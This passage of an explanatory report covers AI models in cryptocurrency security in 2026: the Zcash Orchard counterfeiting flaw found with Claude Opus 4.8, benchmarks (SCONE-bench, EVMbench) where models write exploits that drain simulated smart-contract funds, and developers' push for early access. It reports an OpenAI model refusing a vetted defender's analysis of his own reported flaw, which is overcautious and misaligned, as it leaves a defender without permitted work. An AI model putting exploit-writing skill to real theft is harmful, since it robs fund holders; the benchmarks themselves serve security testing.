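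Networks such as Bitcoin have a worse form of Parcel's problem. Independent operators run the software, and nobody can update it for them, so a published fix can reveal the flaw before most of them install it. Operators running different versions may also disagree about which transactions are valid, and that can split the network in two.

### The Zcash repair

Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide who paid whom and how much, had to solve this problem in June 2026. Shielded Labs, an organisation that supports Zcash, had hired the security researcher Taylor Hornby in April to look for flaws. On May 29, one day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, Hornby used that model and his own harness to find a four-year-old flaw in Orchard, Zcash's newest system for private payments. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that Hornby and the model wrote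 an exploit that created unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network.

The developers repaired the flaw in two steps. *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* explains that a direct patch would have revealed too much to anyone who read the new code. The developers first released an update that switched Orchard off without showing exactly what was wrong. Once the network had accepted that change and nobody could use the flaw, they released the real fix and switched Orchard back on.

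Miners, who add new transactions to the ledger, received the first update only a few hours before it was due to take effect. The first attempt failed, and a second version succeeded about two hours later. Orchard was disabled about three days after Hornby's report and working again a day later. Some users then complained that they couldn't send coins because their wallet software had not caught up.

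Secrecy also required operators to trust an update whose purpose the developers couldn't fully explain. According to The Block's *ZEC rebounds 42% as ZODL founder details two-step emergency upgrade* (2026), some mining pools and exchanges asked for code reviews. This approach worked because Zcash could do without Orchard for a day. Bitcoin's developers could hardly switch off all Bitcoin payments while they finished a patch.

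Nobody yet knows whether a thief had used the flaw earlier, because Orchard hides the records that would show it. Schneier (2026), in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, calls this fragility the fundamental problem with blockchains. That seems too broad, since anyone can count the coins on blockchains that don't hide amounts.

Zcash limits the damage from counterfeiting. It tracks how many coins enter Orchard and lets no more than that number leave. If people put in 100 real coins and a thief made 20 counterfeits, only 100 of the 120 could leave. The total supply would be safe, but if the thief withdrew the counterfeits first, the last honest owners to withdraw would lose 20 coins. Shielded Labs has proposed moving every coin through a similar check into a new system, which would reveal any excess.

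Wilcox and colleagues think earlier theft is unlikely because expert cryptographers had missed the flaw for years and Hornby used AI tools that only "white-hat" researchers had. But Paganini (2026) points out in *Claude Opus Found a Four-Year-Old Hole in Zcash's Privacy Layer* that Opus 4.8 was public. Their argument is therefore reasonable for the years before the model's release but weaker for the four days after it, when a thief could have asked the same model about the same code. Hornby didn't need restricted access to find the flaw, but early access would have let him look for it before thieves could use the model.

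Although no theft was known, the price of Zcash's coin fell by more than half after the flaw was disclosed, from around $630 to $303, before partly recovering. Owners of a cryptocurrency can lose more when a flaw is disclosed than they would from a small theft, which gives its developers a reason to keep flaws secret.

### Simulated thefts

Researchers can measure an attack on a smart contract in dollars by running it on a private copy of the blockchain. In December 2025, Xiao and colleagues, in a project by Anthropic and the research programme MATS, published SCONE-bench, a test built from 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. A model gets each contract's code, a large balance of test money and an hour to write a program that ends with more money than it started with.

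Ten AI models had eight attempts at exploiting each of 405 smart contracts that thieves had already robbed. Together they exploited 207, taking $550 million in simulated money. The models' training data might have included accounts of those thefts, so the better evidence comes from the 34 contracts robbed after that data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, taking up to $4.6 million in simulated money.

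Xiao and colleagues concluded that AI agents could have carried out more than half of 2025's blockchain thefts on their own. This overstates their finding because they left out thefts that relied on stolen keys or deception. The dollar totals also depend on a few rich targets, with two contracts accounting for 92% of the $4.6 million. The estimate that the amount models took doubled every 1.3 months is therefore an unreliable measure of how fast their skill was growing.

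The two flaws found in October 2025 came from a different experiment, closer to what a thief would do. The researchers began with 9.4 million recent contracts and kept 2,849 that had public code, active trading and at least $1,000 available to trade. None had a known flaw. GPT-5 checked all of them once for $3,476 and found two flaws worth $3,694, so a thief would have made a profit of $218.

That profit was tiny, but costs were falling. Over four generations of Claude models, the typical number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70%. If the cost of the whole scan fell by as much, the same thefts would yield a profit of about $2,700.

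A developer can check one contract for an average of $1.22, while a thief pays to check thousands, most of which yield nothing. The developer can also check the contract before putting it on the blockchain, when nobody can rob it and the code is still easy to change. Waiting two days for approval to use a restricted model does little harm at that stage. For an old contract that nobody can change, a head start over thieves helps only if someone can move the money out in time.

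In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in May with 12 contracts that thieves had robbed since January. Claude Mythos Preview robbed all 12 and took $35 million, while the next best Anthropic model took about $20 million. The increase from the earlier $4.6 million doesn't measure progress, because the contracts were different, but the gap of about $15 million between the two models reflects a difference in ability, because both were tested on the same contracts. Restriction kept some of that ability from thieves, though they could already have taken more than half as much with the weaker model.

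Anthropic has publicly released SCONE-bench's contracts and harness. Xiao and colleagues argued that attackers already had good financial reasons to build such tools, while developers needed a way to test their contracts. Even a company that restricts its strongest model can evidently accept the case for open tools when attackers can easily build their own.

### Finding, patching and exploiting in EVMbench

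SCONE-bench tests only whether models can steal funds. EVMbench, which OpenAI built with the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm and released in February 2026, also tests defence. It uses flaws found in 40 professional reviews of smart contracts. Models must find the flaws, patch them without breaking the contract, or exploit them to drain money on a private blockchain.

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports results for an early version of the benchmark with 120 flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex was best at exploiting flaws, succeeding 72% of the time, but it patched only 41.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 was best at finding flaws, at 45.6%. In a version with 117 flaws, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 71%, more than twice the 33.3% that GPT-5 had managed about six months earlier.

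OpenAI suggests that models did best at theft because they had a clear goal, which was to keep trying until the money was gone. When asked to find every flaw, they sometimes stopped after one. Missing flaws matters much more to a defender, who needs to find them all, than to a thief, who may need only one. If a contract has three flaws and a model has a 45.6% chance of finding each, independently of the others, it will find at least one 84% of the time but all three only 9% of the time.

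OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that sells reviews of smart contracts, found that at least four of the 120 flaws in EVMbench were labelled high severity but could not be exploited in practice. Four is too few to explain the gap between exploiting and patching. A more serious limit is that the most heavily used contracts get more scrutiny than those in EVMbench, so they may be harder to steal from. The grading also gives models no credit for finding a real flaw that the human reviewers missed, which may make the models look worse at finding flaws than they are.

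These results are also old by AI standards. Mythos Preview's perfect score on the 12 contracts from 2026 shows that theft has become easier for models since February, but it doesn't show whether patching has kept up.

### The developers' request for access

Cryptocurrency developers complained about restricted release from the start. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April, JPMorganChase already had access to the restricted Claude model. One Bitcoin developer asked why Anthropic wasn't working with cryptocurrency projects, and Anthropic declined to reply, according to Protos' *Secret Claude model ‘better than all but the most skilled humans’*.

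The complaint became an organised campaign on August 10, when the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, published an open letter with more than 70 signatories, including exchanges, mining firms and open-source groups. According to Antipov's summary in *У хакеров — ИИ последнего поколения, у защитников — модели попроще* (2026), the signatories argue that AI companies and their partners sometimes get new abilities months before everyone else, while the people who maintain Bitcoin's main software often lack this early access. Bitcoin holds more than $1 trillion, and a flaw in a wallet or a cryptographic library can lead directly to theft.

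The signatories wanted permanent programs to give vetted defenders, including independent developers and small nonprofits, early access to the strongest models. They also asked for enough computing power for long automated searches, a safe way to examine unpublished code, and direct contact with the AI companies' security teams. The institute said several maintainers had separately reported sophisticated AI-assisted attacks that were overwhelming their small teams. The reports are concerning, but they are not tied to any particular theft.

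On July 30, thieves began exploiting a flaw in Coldcard, a device for storing bitcoin. Volunteers then formed the Bitcoin Red Team to search for other flaws. By August 8 they had scanned 501 projects and produced 7,958 findings, 1,280 of which they rated high or critical. They relied mainly on the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Chinese AI Beats Restricted OpenAI and Anthropic Cybersecurity Models, Bitcoin Industry Warns*.

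One of the group's leaders, Rob Hamilton, runs a company that insures bitcoin. He had passed OpenAI's identity check, but OpenAI's model still stopped him from analysing code in which he had already reported a flaw. Days later he got access to Daybreak Blue and was blocked again after 19 minutes of testing attacks. OpenAI intends that work for its Red tier, which is for organisations, rather than for Blue. Still, a defender shouldn't have to learn this by being refused during an emergency.

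Bitcoin Magazine, which is not neutral about Bitcoin, presents this as Chinese AI beating American AI. The developers' experience shows only that a weaker model is more useful when the stronger one refuses to answer. The open letter itself calls open-weight models less capable. The scan's totals are unconfirmed, though maintainers validated many of the serious findings. AI models often exaggerate severity, so the number of real emergencies was probably far below 1,280.

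The volunteers got a lot done without Mythos, which supports the case for open weights. But thieves could download Kimi K3 on the same day as the volunteers, so an open-weight model gives these developers access without the head start that the letter asked for.

### The AI companies' answers

Anthropic and OpenAI have answered mostly with general commitments. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that on August 27 they joined more than 100 other organisations in a letter urging leading AI companies to provide access, money and training to those who defend critical infrastructure. The developers and the companies might disagree about whether a Bitcoin wallet counts as critical infrastructure.

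Anthropic chose its June partners partly by how many people an attack could affect, while the Bitcoin developers emphasise how much money an attack could take. A small wallet library whose few users hold a lot of money could rank low on the first measure and high on the second. Counting people seems fairer for deciding who gets access first, but it gives little weight to software that thieves could exploit to steal unusually large sums immediately.

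OpenAI's subsidised access, which starts with the United States, includes open-source maintainers. But its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* tells applicants not to describe vulnerabilities in the form, so the form can't serve as the direct security line that the letter requested. Anthropic's Defense Access has since met part of the request by accepting individuals and offering Mythos 5.2, but it doesn't promise them the next model before the public gets it.

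### What thieves did in 2026

None of three large cryptocurrency thefts in 2026 has a published link to an AI model that found a flaw or wrote an exploit.

| Theft | Reported loss | How the thieves got in | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance, October | $6.3 billion | Fake job interviews, malware and stolen credentials | Thieves compromised an internal AI tool |
| Drift | $290 million | An elaborate deception involving fake companies | None |
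| Coldcard, from July 30 | Well over $100 million | A flaw that made wallets' secret keys too predictable | None |

Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, lost $6.3 billion to attackers who deceived its engineers. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) traces the theft to June, when an engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malware. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about its developers. In September, another engineer went through a fake job interview and downloaded an infected assignment. The attackers spread to two more computers in October, reached the systems that approve transfers, and began moving money. US agencies blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility.

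On November 2, EconoTimes noted that nothing Binance had disclosed connected the theft to AI. The full account the next day described AI as both a target and a tool. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers used an internal AI tool while breaking in. They may also have used other AI, but the size of the theft is not evidence that they did, because North Korean groups were stealing billions from cryptocurrency companies with similar methods years before AI could find serious flaws.

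Restricting Mythos would not have stopped anyone from sending Binance's engineer an infected assignment. Binance could have limited the damage more by preparing for a break-in. It lost time because it had to invent procedures for revoking access while the attack was under way, though it got other platforms to freeze about $2.85 billion in assets. Cryptocurrency transfers are hard to reverse, but a company that cooperates can still freeze stolen money that passes through it.

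The Coldcard theft did start with a software flaw, and it required yet another kind of repair. New software can't make an existing secret key less predictable, so owners had to create new keys and move their bitcoin to them before a thief guessed the old ones. AI later helped volunteers look for similar flaws, but that isn't evidence of how the thieves found this one.

The 12 contracts in the May test had also been robbed in real life, and Mythos Preview could repeat every theft. The original thieves may or may not have used AI. The blockchain records only the transactions, which look the same whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Investigators might learn more from a thief's files or from an AI company's logs of its users. A thief who runs Kimi K3 on private hardware leaves no such logs, so the public record may never show that some thefts involved AI.
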